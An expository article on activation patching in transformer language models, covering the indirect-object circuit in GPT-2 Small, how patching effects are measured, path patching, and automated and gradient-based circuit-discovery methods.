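# Activation patching in transformers: whether a patched circuit is complete and whether patching isolates a causal pathway

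## Transformers, circuits and the two assumptions

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network affect its output. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces an internal value with the corresponding value from a run on a different input, and measures how the output changes. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations a trained network performs. Researchers mainly use activation patching on transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

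Researchers use patching experiments to conclude that a small set of components, called a circuit, accounts for some behaviour of the model, or that an effect travels from one component to another along a particular path. Both conclusions require assumptions beyond the measurements, and much of the literature since 2022 is about those assumptions.

### The transformer as a graph

A transformer language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and at the last position produces a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in most of the early circuit research, has 12 layers, 124 million parameters and vectors of 768 numbers. Each layer contains attention heads (12 in GPT-2 Small) followed by one MLP layer, a small feed-forward network that processes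 each token position separately.

Attention heads are the parts that move information between positions. A head compares a query vector, computed at the position it writes to, with a key vector at each position it could read from. The comparison gives each of those positions a weight, and a head "attends" to a token when that token's weight is large. The head then copies a weighted mix of value vectors from the positions it reads. Changing a head's queries or keys therefore changes where it reads from, while changing its values changes what it copies from the same positions.

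Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this architecture in the form that circuit research has used since. Each token position has a running sum, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's own vector. Every head and every MLP layer computes its output from the current sum (after a normalisation step that rescales it) and adds the result back in. Whatever a component adds stays in the stream unless a later component adds its negative, and a linear map turns the final sum into logits. Elhage and colleagues mostly analysed toy models with no MLP layers and at most two layers of attention, but the additive structure also holds for large models because it is part of the architecture.

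Because the stream is a sum, the output of a head in layer 3 is still present as one term when the heads in layer 9 read the stream, so it can reach them without going through layer 4. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph with an edge from every component to every later component. GPT-2 Small has 156 components (144 heads and 12 MLP layers). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) counts 32,491 edges, including the input and output as nodes and counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately. A change to one early head can therefore reach the output by a very large number of routes.

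### One patch, in words

GPT-2-style models complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a three-step procedure for finding which components supply the location. One runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores the activation of one component, such as the output of an attention head, and then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of the component's own. If the model now outputs "Paris", the component is involved in recalling the landmark's location.

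The Colosseum run is the base run and the Eiffel Tower run is the source run. Everything upstream of the patched component is the same as in an ordinary run on the Colosseum prompt. Downstream components use the altered residual stream to compute their outputs, which is how the patch affects the answer. Usually the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" move only part of the way toward their values in the Eiffel Tower run, not far enough to flip the answer, and the researcher records how far they move.

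The components that patching can find depend on how the two prompts differ. Both prompts here are English sentences that mention a landmark and call for the name of a place. A component that handles one of these shared properties has nearly the same activation in both runs, so swapping the activations changes little, however important the component is. If the source were an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, the same experiment would identify components that handle the prompt's language and miss those that store locations.

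### Circuits and the indirect object task

A circuit is a subgraph of the model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. To test such a claim, they need to run the circuit without the rest of the model. They usually do this by ablation, replacing the activation of everything outside the circuit with a value that carries no information about the particular input, and then check whether the behaviour survives. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) accordingly define a circuit operationally as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. They accept that the result varies with how one draws the graph, selects the edges and scores the outcome.

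The best-known circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject, who appears twice. The paper calls this task indirect object identification (IOI) and uses test sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

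A simple procedure for solving the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. Wang and colleagues reported a circuit of 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that implements roughly this procedure. They found it by working backwards from the output with path patching, a variant of activation patching that alters only what one component passes to another.

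The circuit ends with three Name Mover heads, in layers 9 and 10. They act at the last position of the sentence, attend mostly to "Mary" (average weight 0.59), and copy the attended name into the residual stream, which raises that name's logit. To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues computed from the weights what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

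Wang and colleagues then traced the circuit back a step to find out why the Name Movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". They found that four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-Inhibition heads, affect the Name Movers' queries. These heads also act at the last position, and they attend mainly to the second "John". When the researchers replaced what the four heads send to the Name Movers' queries with activations from a sentence containing three unrelated names, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". One part of the signal identifies the repeated name, and another, which has a stronger effect, identifies the position of its first occurrence. Roughly, the S-Inhibition heads write a signal that steers the Name Movers away from the first "John", so they copy the name at the other position.

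The S-Inhibition heads read the position from the second "John", where earlier heads that detect the repetition have written it. The 26 heads also include some that make the right answer less likely, and backup heads that take over when someone ablates the Name Movers.

GPT-2 Small is very different from current models, but its IOI circuit has become a standard test case for interpretability methods. CircuitKIT, the software library presented in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), includes IOI as a built-in task. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) re-examined the link between the S-Inhibition and Name Mover heads to test whether the measured effect of one head still holds after another head changes.

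### The two assumptions

A patching result shows only how much the output changed when a given activation was replaced on given prompts. The account of the IOI circuit goes further, naming the heads involved and describing a signal that passes from one group of heads to another. Getting from such measurements to this account requires two assumptions, which Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call circuit completeness and pathway exclusivity.

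Completeness is the assumption that patching identifies all the components that contribute to the behaviour. These must include components that make no difference in an ordinary run but would if others were missing. Otherwise, the account would give wrong predictions when someone removed part of the circuit.

The pathway assumption is that a patch changes the output through the same route that carries the information when the model runs without intervention. A route consists of components, the connections between them, and directions within each activation vector. Directions are included because a component can write several unrelated things into the residual stream at once.

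Either assumption can fail while the other holds. Wang and colleagues give the example of two copies of a mechanism that run in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher could trace all of one copy correctly and never discover the other. Conversely, even when the list of contributing components is complete, a patch that replaces only part of an activation can activate a connection that is inactive on ordinary inputs, so the model produces the predicted answer by a route it does not normally use.

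Lin and Liu complain that the IOI work left its assumptions unstated. This seems too harsh about completeness, which Wang and colleagues made one of their three criteria for a good circuit. They tested for it and reported that their own circuit failed the hardest version of the test. The complaint is stronger for the pathway assumption, which Wang and colleagues did not discuss in those terms. But Makelov and colleagues revealed the failure Lin and Liu have in mind only a year later, and it arises from patching part of an activation, whereas Wang and colleagues replaced the whole output of a head. Lin and Liu also examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They chose the ten deliberately, so this illustrates a habit without measuring how common it is.

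### What a circuit claim is relative to

Both assumptions refer to "the behaviour" and "the components", which have no definite meaning until the researcher chooses a set of components, a set of inputs, an intervention and an output measure. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that each differed from all the others in at least one of these choices. They argue that the choices partly define the task, because what a circuit must do to pass a test depends on the ablation used.

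The IOI circuit contains only attention heads, because Wang and colleagues left out the MLP layers. Removing any single MLP layer other than the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first made the model unable to do the task. So the 26 heads could at most be a complete set of the attention heads involved in the task. The size of the components also matters. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each example of six tasks in five more recent models. When the units were heads and whole MLP layers, a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit consisted of components that recurred in at least half of the examples of that task, compared with 3.9% when the units were individual MLP neurons.

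The inputs came from fixed templates in which only the subject's name repeats. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the other name too ("Mary had a good day"), the model assigned the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from under 1%. The S-Inhibition heads now also attended to the second "Mary", which the published account does not cover.

They ablated activations by replacing them with averages over sentences that contain three different names. Averaging over the IOI sentences themselves would have been a weaker test. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so the averages would have kept the information that a name was repeated, and the ablated model could still have used it.

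The logit difference compares only two names, so it does not detect a component that raises both names' logits equally, even if the model would not produce a name at all without that component. GPT-2 Small gives the right name an average probability of 49%, which means that much of its computation at that position concerns alternatives the measure ignores.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the general point in the vocabulary of causal inference. Ablating a circuit shows an effect of the chosen ablation on the evaluated prompts, but does not yet single out one place in the model as responsible. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) shows how much the requirement matters on the same task and model. It looked for the smallest set of heads that reaches 0.9 on its own measure of sufficiency. No pair scores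 above 0.466, and the smallest qualifying set consists of three S-Inhibition heads.

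## What an activation patch measures

The effect of an activation patch is a single number that depends on the pair of prompts, the direction of the swap and the metric used to score the output.

### The procedure and the formula

Measuring the effect takes three runs of the model and two prompts with the same number of tokens but different correct answers. The researcher runs the model on the source prompt and stores the activation, runs it on the base prompt without intervening (the base run), and then runs it on the base prompt again, replacing the model's own activation with the stored one (the patched run).

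For the comparison, let z be the logit of the source prompt's answer minus the logit of the base prompt's answer. This is a logit difference, so it equals the log odds of the source answer over the base answer. The effect of the patch is z in the patched run minus z in the base run. The total effect is z in the source run minus z in the base run, the change that comes from replacing the whole prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the first by the second:

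normalised effect = (z patched − z base) / (z source − z base)

A value of 0 means the patch left the answer where it was in the base run, and a value of 1 means it moved the answer as far as a new prompt would have. Values below 0 and above 1 also occur. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) divides the mean effect over a set of prompt pairs by the mean total effect. Dividing pair by pair would let a few pairs with a total effect near zero dominate the average.

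Suppose the base prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the source prompt is the same except that Mary gives the drink. The base answer is "Mary" and the source answer is "John". With illustrative numbers, the base run gives "Mary" a logit of 16 and "John" a logit of 13, so z is −3. The source run gives the reverse, so z is +3 and the total effect is 6. The researcher patches the output of one S-Inhibition head, and the logits become 15.2 for "Mary" and 13.7 for "John". Now z is −1.5, so the effect is 1.5 and the normalised effect is 0.25. "Mary" is still the more likely answer, but the odds of "Mary" over "John" have dropped from about 20 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1.

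### A patch as an indirect effect

The same quantity appears in causal mediation analysis, the study of how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate variable. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), Pearl considers a drug that gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. He defines the drug's natural indirect effect as the change that would follow if doctors withheld the drug but gave each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. The natural direct effect is the change that would follow if each patient got the drug but took as much aspirin as they would have without it.

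A researcher can measure these effects for a single example by running a network on both inputs, whereas an ordinary trial can't observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this to study gender bias in GPT-2 models. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", the model continues with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. To find how much of that change passes through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and gave the neuron the value it has for "man". This is an activation patch. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) notes that *causal tracing* and *interchange intervention* are other names for the same computation.

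The indirect effect is the effect through a site when the prompt and all activations that do not depend on the site keep their base values. Components downstream of the site still respond to the patch, so the effect includes every route from the site to the output. The stored activation likewise reflects every route by which the source prompt influenced the site. Separating these routes requires path patching.

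Pearl also proved that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. For a patch, this means that the part of the total effect it does not produce equals the further change from keeping the patched activation and switching the rest of the prompt to the source. In a linear model, this remainder does not depend on the site's activation, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Transformers are not linear, so the remainder can depend on that activation.

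### Why single-site effects need not add up

The effects of patching several sites can sum to more than the total effect when the sites are on the same path. For example, patching an S-Inhibition head also changes the Name Movers' output. A researcher who patches both groups separately and adds the results counts part of the effect twice. In a chain where each component passes everything to the next, every patch has a normalised effect of 1, so the effects of two patches sum to 2.

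The sum can also fall short of the joint effect, because some components have little effect until others change too. In GPT-2 Small, Vig and colleagues found that the effects of single neurons on prompts about professions summed to 4.0, while patching all the neurons together gave 112.3, which is the total effect by definition. For attention heads, which they tested on a different set of sentences, the sum stayed within about 11% of the joint effect. They concluded that neurons reinforce one another and that heads work mostly independently.

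Part of this contrast comes from their output measure. Vig and colleagues scored the proportional change in a ratio of probabilities. Independent contributions add in the log odds, so they multiply in the ratio. If two patches each add 1 to the log odds and neither influences the other, each raises the ratio by 172% alone, and together they raise it by 639%. On the sentences used for the heads, GPT-2 Small's total effect was only 0.25, small enough that adding and multiplying give nearly the same result.

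Zhang and Nanda made a similar comparison in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), using factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They patched 3, 5 or 10 adjacent MLP layers at once and compared the effect with the sum of the single-layer effects. The highest joint effect was 1.40 times the highest sum for 3 layers, 1.75 times for 5 and 1.59 times for 10. These ratios are based on probability, but the gap was typically at least 20% across measures, so the probability scale does not explain all of it. Zhang and Nanda suggest that a joint patch also stops base information from re-entering between the patched layers, and that several layers may together do something that none of them can do alone.

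### Noising and denoising

Researchers often call the two prompts clean and corrupted, where the clean prompt is the one on which the model shows the behaviour of interest. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run, and noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe denoising as a test of whether the patched activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether the model needs their clean values to maintain it.

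They illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising the head does not restore it, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the neuron does, because its stored value already includes the head's contribution.

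A successful denoising patch finds a cross-section of the circuit, a set of places that together carry all the necessary information at some stage of the computation. This cross-section can leave out everything upstream of it. A successful noising patch shows that a component belongs to the circuit, but noising can miss a component if others can take over its function.

In a linear model, noising and denoising a site have effects of equal size, which follows from Pearl's result. In a transformer, any difference between the two effects measures how much the site's influence depends on the rest of the prompt. Researchers use the term "indirect effect" for both. Pearl, like Vig and colleagues, starts from the original input and inserts the new value of the intermediate variable. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, start from the new input, restore the original value,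 and measure how much of the effect is lost.

For the Mary and John pair, the labels "clean" and "corrupted" are arbitrary, since both prompts call for an indirect object. If a dataset contains every such pair in both orders, noising and denoising use the same runs. The direction of patching matters more when the corrupted prompt does not call for the behaviour, for example when it contains three different names.

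### The choice of corrupted prompt

Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways of corrupting an IOI sentence and the information that each one lets a patch trace. For the clean prompt "Mary and John … John", four of them are:

| Corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John … Mary" | which name repeats | identity and position of the indirect object |
| "John and Mary … Mary" | the two names trade places throughout | identity of the indirect object, not its position |
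| "Mary and John … Alice" | no name repeats | the fact that a name repeats |
| "Alice and Bob … Charlie" | all the names, and none repeats | all the components relevant to the task |

The choice between the first two affects what patching can detect in the S-Inhibition heads. With "John and Mary … Mary" as the corrupted prompt, the repeated name is still the second of the two names introduced. The stronger, positional part of these heads' signal is therefore the same in both runs, and patching cannot detect it. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes when exploring, to find out what a component tracks, and broad changes when testing a finished circuit.

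In 2022, Meng and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the vectors of a prompt's key words instead of using a second prompt, then restored clean activations one site at a time. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with replacing the key words by similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, Gaussian noise produced a clear peak in the effect of the MLP layers around layer 16. This peak was two to five times as high as the one from word replacement, which hardly stood out. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, word replacement gave the sharper result.

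One experiment on the IOI task corrupted the second "John" with either word replacement or Gaussian noise, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. With probability as the measure, word replacement detected one of the three Name Movers and three of the four S-Inhibition heads, while Gaussian noise detected no Name Movers and two S-Inhibition heads.

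Zhang and Nanda suspect that Gaussian noise disrupts the model's mechanism as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the Name Movers give the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Word replacement preserves this pattern with the names exchanged, whereas under noise the heads split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the values of the S-Inhibition heads recovers the whole effect under word replacement (1.04 on the normalised scale) but only about half of it under noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it fits the worry that a model may behave abnormally on inputs unlike any in its training data. They recommend word replacement when a suitable substitute exists, and Heimersheim and Nanda noted in 2024 that Gaussian noise had fallen out of use.

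The choice of words to corrupt mattered as much as the method of corruption. When Zhang and Nanda changed the two names in the opening clause and kept the second "John", almost every combination of method and measure detected all three Name Movers.

### The choice of output measure

The logit difference suits transformers because a component's contribution to the residual stream changes the logits roughly in proportion. The effect on a token's probability, however, also depends on how likely the token was beforehand. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

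Probability also can't fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the right answer. The IOI circuit has two such heads. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John", the corrupted run gave the original answer a probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Patching one of the heads lowered it by 0.022, short of their detection threshold of about 0.027, though they could detect the head using logit difference. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was 0.0005, and they detected neither head using probability.

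The measure can also change where in a sentence an effect appears to be. Meng and colleagues proposed that models recall a fact at the last token of its subject. Zhang and Nanda examined this in GPT-2 XL with word replacement. When they measured probability, the MLP effects at that token summed to 4.33 times those at the subject's middle tokens. When they measured the logit difference in the same runs, the ratio was 1.22, so strong support for the proposal became weak.

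The logit difference rises when the source answer becomes more likely, but also when the base answer becomes less likely. In the Mary and John example, a patch that destroyed all information about the names would make the two logits equal. That would move z from −3 to 0, a normalised effect of 0.5, without transferring anything from the source prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the two logits separately. They also suggest computing several measures, and say they trust the logit difference most where the measures disagree.

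They advise against using accuracy and other all-or-nothing measures for exploration. The S-Inhibition patch in the example cut the odds on "Mary" by more than three quarters, but accuracy would not change because "Mary" stayed ahead.

### Complete and partial cuts

For some sites, we can know the normalised effect before running the experiment. Tanyel and Ayvaz call a site a complete cut if the output depends on the prompt only through the activations there. The residual stream at all token positions of one layer is a complete cut, provided the prompts have the same length and each layer reads only the output of the layer before. The final layer's output at the last position is also a complete cut, because the model computes its logits from it.

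Patching a complete cut reproduces the source run's output exactly, because the remaining layers receive the same activations as in the source run and use the same weights, position information and attention mask. The normalised effect is therefore 1 for every layer, model and task, so recovering 100% of the total effect by patching all positions of layer 10 provides no information about layer 10.

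Most experiments patch less than a whole layer. If researchers patch a single position, later layers still receive the base-run activations from the other positions. If they patch the output of one head, the rest of the residual stream bypasses the patch. Tanyel and Ayvaz call a proper part of a layer, such as one position, a partial cut when the output also depends on the rest of that layer. In their example from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, two movie reviews differ in an adjective and a verb. Patching the residual stream at either word in layer 2 moves the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer.

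At a partial cut, the effect can also exceed the total effect, even when the patch copies whole activations. In Pythia-410m, another small language model, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the adjective and verb positions together on a sentiment task. They measured 120.3% of the total effect at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15, and the lower ends of the confidence intervals were at least 104%. This happened in only one of the seven models they tested. Patching the remaining positions would complete the cut and bring the effect to exactly 100%. With the two words already patched, the source activations at the other positions must therefore move the answer back by about 20% of the total effect.

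### What a large effect and a zero effect license

A large denoising effect shows that, on the prompts studied, patching the source activation into this site is enough to move the answer that far with the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the individual logits rule out the possibility that the patch merely damaged the model's computation, the site carries information about the difference between the prompts, and later components respond to it. The result does not show that the site computed this information. For example, the final layer's output at the last position has a normalised effect of 1 on every task, even though it only collects what earlier components wrote. Other sites can also have large effects, because the effects of different sites do not add up to a fixed total.

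A large noising effect shows that the model's answer on the clean prompt depends on the site's normal activation, but the site may have no special connection to the task. The first MLP layer of GPT-2 strongly influences the output whatever the prompt is about, so Zhang and Nanda set aside the large effects they found in the first three layers.

A zero effect supports much weaker conclusions than a nonzero one because it has many possible causes. Later components may not use the activation, or another component may have compensated for the change. The activation may matter only in combination with one that the researcher left at its base value. Effects along two routes from the site may cancel, or effects on different prompt pairs may cancel in the average. The patch may have raised both answers' logits equally. The activation may also have been nearly identical in the two runs, which a researcher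 can check by comparing the stored activation with the one it replaces. If they hardly differ, the experiment did not test the site and needs a different source prompt.

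## Tracing an effect along one path

Ordinary patching of an S-Inhibition head measures the head's combined effect along every route to the output, because any later component that reads the altered residual stream can respond. It therefore doesn't show whether the head acts through the Name Movers' queries, as researchers claim it does in the IOI circuit. Path patching tests that claim by letting the source activation reach only those queries.

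### Path patching step by step

Wang and colleagues defined path patching for one sending head and a set of receivers. A receiver is either the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream. To measure how much an S-Inhibition head affects the answer through the Name Movers' queries, one proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on the base prompt and on the source prompt, and store the activations from both runs.
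2. Run the base prompt again with the S-Inhibition head's output set to its source value. Freeze the outputs of all other attention heads at their base values, but let the MLP layers and normalisation steps recompute.
3. During this run, compute the queries that the Name Movers would form from the altered residual stream, and store them.
4. Run the base prompt a last time with the S-Inhibition head back at its normal value. Insert the stored queries into the Name Movers and let every later component recompute.
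5. Read off the logit difference and subtract its value in the base run.

Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 prompt pairs.

Freezing the other heads blocks any route from the sender to the Name Movers that passes through another head. Routes through MLP layers stay open, so a "direct" effect in the IOI work is one that passes through no other attention head. Freezing the MLP layers too would give a narrower direct effect. After the Name Movers, the effect can reach the output by any route, because the last run recomputes all later components.

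The same procedure measures a head's direct effect on the logits when the receiver is the final residual stream. Wang and colleagues identified the Name Movers this way. When they used the S-Inhibition heads' values as receivers, they found four earlier heads with a significant effect. Two attend from the second "John" to the first, and the other two attend to the token just after the first "John".

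### Direct and path-specific effects

A component's direct effect on the output is the change in the output when it receives the component's source value and all other components keep their base values. A path-specific effect extends this to any chosen set of paths. The source value travels along those paths, and all others carry base values. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) generalised path patching to arbitrary sets of paths and showed that it computes the path-specific effect that Pearl had defined. The method gives each reader of a component its own copy of that component and repeats this back to the input, so that every path starts at its own copy of the input, which can hold either the base or the source prompt.

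A small network shows how patching a single path differs from ordinary patching. The residual stream starts with the input, a number x. Component F adds 2x to the stream, which then holds 3x. Component G reads this value and adds its square to the stream. The final state of the stream is the output, so F affects the output both directly and through G. The input is 1 in the base run and 2 in the source run.

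| What takes its source value | G reads | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (base run) | 3 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 0 |
| F, for all its readers | 5 | 25 + 5 = 30 | 18 |
| F, for the output only | 3 | 9 + 5 = 14 | 2 |
| F, for G only | 5 | 25 + 3 = 28 | 16 |
| the whole input (source run) | 6 | 36 + 6 = 42 | 30 |

An ordinary patch of F has an effect of 18, which path patching splits into a direct effect of 2 and an effect of 16 through G. The ordinary patch would have the same effect if G did not depend on F and F's direct effect were nine times as large.

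The two effects add up to 18 because the output is the sum of what arrives along the two paths. Effects don't add up like this when the paths meet at a nonlinear component. The input also reaches G without passing through F, and sending the source value along that path alone has an effect of 7. Sending it along both paths into G has an effect of 27, which is more than the sum of the separate effects, 16 and 7.

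Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use path patching to test whole explanations. They feed the source input to every path that an explanation treats as unimportant and check whether the output stays the same. One test concerned induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. In the standard account, one attention head records at each token which token preceded it. When a token recurs, a later head uses this record to find the token that followed it the first time and copies that token.

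The test used a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers. A score of 0% corresponds to assuming that the later heads don't matter, and 100% means that the loss on every token is unchanged. The paths in the standard account scored 28.2%. Adding routes through other first-layer heads, and routes that let one later head raise the probability of any token that had already appeared, increased the score to 73.5%. The standard paths therefore carried some of the effect in this model, but other routes carried much of it.

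### Pruning edges one at a time

Choosing senders and receivers by hand is slow in a graph with 32,491 edges. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full graph and visits the components from output to input. At each component, it goes through the incoming edges one by one, replacing the edge's value with the source value and running the model.

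ACDC then compares the next-token probabilities with those of the intact model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If cutting the edge raises the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC leaves it cut; otherwise, ACDC restores it. Earlier cuts remain in place, so they affect each later test, and in one experiment the order in which ACDC tested the edges changed the result.

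One test of ACDC used GPT-2 Small's completions of sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model favours years after 1517. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found. This is good evidence that the algorithm adds few spurious edges, but weaker evidence that it finds all the real ones. On the IOI task, with logit difference as the criterion, ACDC left out the heads that lower the right answer's logit. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds. On two tiny transformers built to run known programs, ACDC did poorly when it used source activations as replacement values, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it used zeros.

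### Estimating every edge from gradients

ACDC needs a run of the model for each edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, instead estimate the effects of all edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses the gradient, the rate at which the output measure changes when a value changes slightly:

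score of an edge = (source value − base value) · (gradient at the receiver's input in the base run)

The researcher then ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top k. In the small network, the edge from F to G carries 2 in the base run and 4 in the source run. G squares a stream value of 3, so the gradient there is 6 and the score is 12, while the true effect is 16. F's direct edge to the output has a score of 2, which is exact because that route is linear.

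EAP recovered the edges of published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. But its scores were poor estimates of the true patching effects, explaining only 27% of their variance in a small model that completes Python documentation. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first to discard most edges and then ACDC on the rest.

### Where the linear estimate fails

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant from the base value to the source value. For the largest outliers in their data, Syed and colleagues found that the effect levelled off between the two values, so EAP overestimated it. EAP underestimates the effect when the measure is flat around the base value and changes only further away, so an important edge gets a score near zero. With KL divergence as the measure, every edge scores exactly zero, because the divergence is at its minimum in the unpatched run.

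*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) addresses this by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two prompts' token vectors. The paper uses five blends and calls the method EAP-IG, after an older technique, integrated gradients. On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as those from EAP, though circuits built from real patching effects were sometimes more faithful than both.

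In the small network, EAP-IG with five blends scores the edge from F to G at 16.8, much closer to 16 than EAP's 12. But with more blends the score would approach 18 instead of the effect of patching that edge alone, because blending the whole input also changes the other term in G's input.

Since 2025 researchers have tried several other corrections. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. Its rules treat some quantities, such as the attention weights and the scaling factor in normalisation, as constants in the backward pass. For the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large on the IOI task, the correlation with true patching effects was 0.006 for gradient estimates and 0.956 for RelP scores. But RelP scores components rather than edges, so it doesn't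 identify paths. Holding the attention weights constant also stops credit from flowing back through queries and keys, including the queries through which the S-Inhibition heads act on the Name Movers.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order term to the gradient estimate to account for how the gradient changes. In the small network this term is 4, which raises the score from 12 to exactly 16. The paper reports that plain gradient estimates understated the effect of one head in the IOI circuit by a factor of 4.4. The corrected scores gave better circuits than EAP and EAP-IG in five of six settings of MIB, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods. The exception was IOI in Google's Gemma-2-2B model.

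EAP-GP replaces EAP-IG's straight line between the prompts with a path that adapts to the model, which takes about twice as much compute. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), EAP-GP did worse than EAP-IG on both tasks tested. On IOI in a normally trained model, the area under its faithfulness curve was −0.97, against 0.87 for EAP-IG. Seth and colleagues recommend EAP-IG as the default in their library. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that EAP and EAP-IG still need a source prompt aligned with the base prompt.

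*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) changes ACDC's search by using reinforcement learning to train a single program to prune edges for twelve behaviours of GPT-2 Small. The program can cut up to 30 edges before running the model again, and it rescores the remaining edges after each choice, so it can learn not to remove two edges that matter only together. It starts from the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest, so it misses any important edge ranked lower. On seven new behaviours, after a little further training, it found circuits of 290 to 700 edges with faithfulness scores between 0.89 and 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. Khadka acknowledges that a separate search for each behaviour still finds smaller circuits with less computation.

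Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, applied ACDC's pruning to image models. To keep the number of edges manageable, they merged the inputs of all the heads in a layer. This divides the number of edges by roughly the number of heads per layer, but a path in the resulting circuit no longer specifies which head receives the signal.

### Linked edges without a working path

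Better scores for single edges don't guarantee that the edges form a path. The top k edges may not be connected, so Hanna and colleagues remove components left without incoming or outgoing edges. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) points out a deeper problem that remains even when the edges connect. Counterfactual dependence is not transitive, so B can depend on A, and C on B, without C depending on A.

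In Mueller's example, which comes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a hiker sees a boulder rolling down the mountain, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking. But the boulder made no difference to whether the hiker survived, since the hiker would have been in no danger without it.

A circuit can contain a path that carries no effect from its start to its end, even if every edge passes its test. Suppose that head A supplies component B with the name that repeats in a sentence, and another head supplies B with the name's position. B writes the name and the position along separate directions of the residual stream. Component C reads only the position, component D reads only the name, and both affect the answer. Cutting the edge from A to B changes the answer through D, and cutting the edge from B to C changes it through C. An algorithm such as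 ACDC would correctly keep both edges, so the diagram would contain a path from A through B to C even though A does not affect C.

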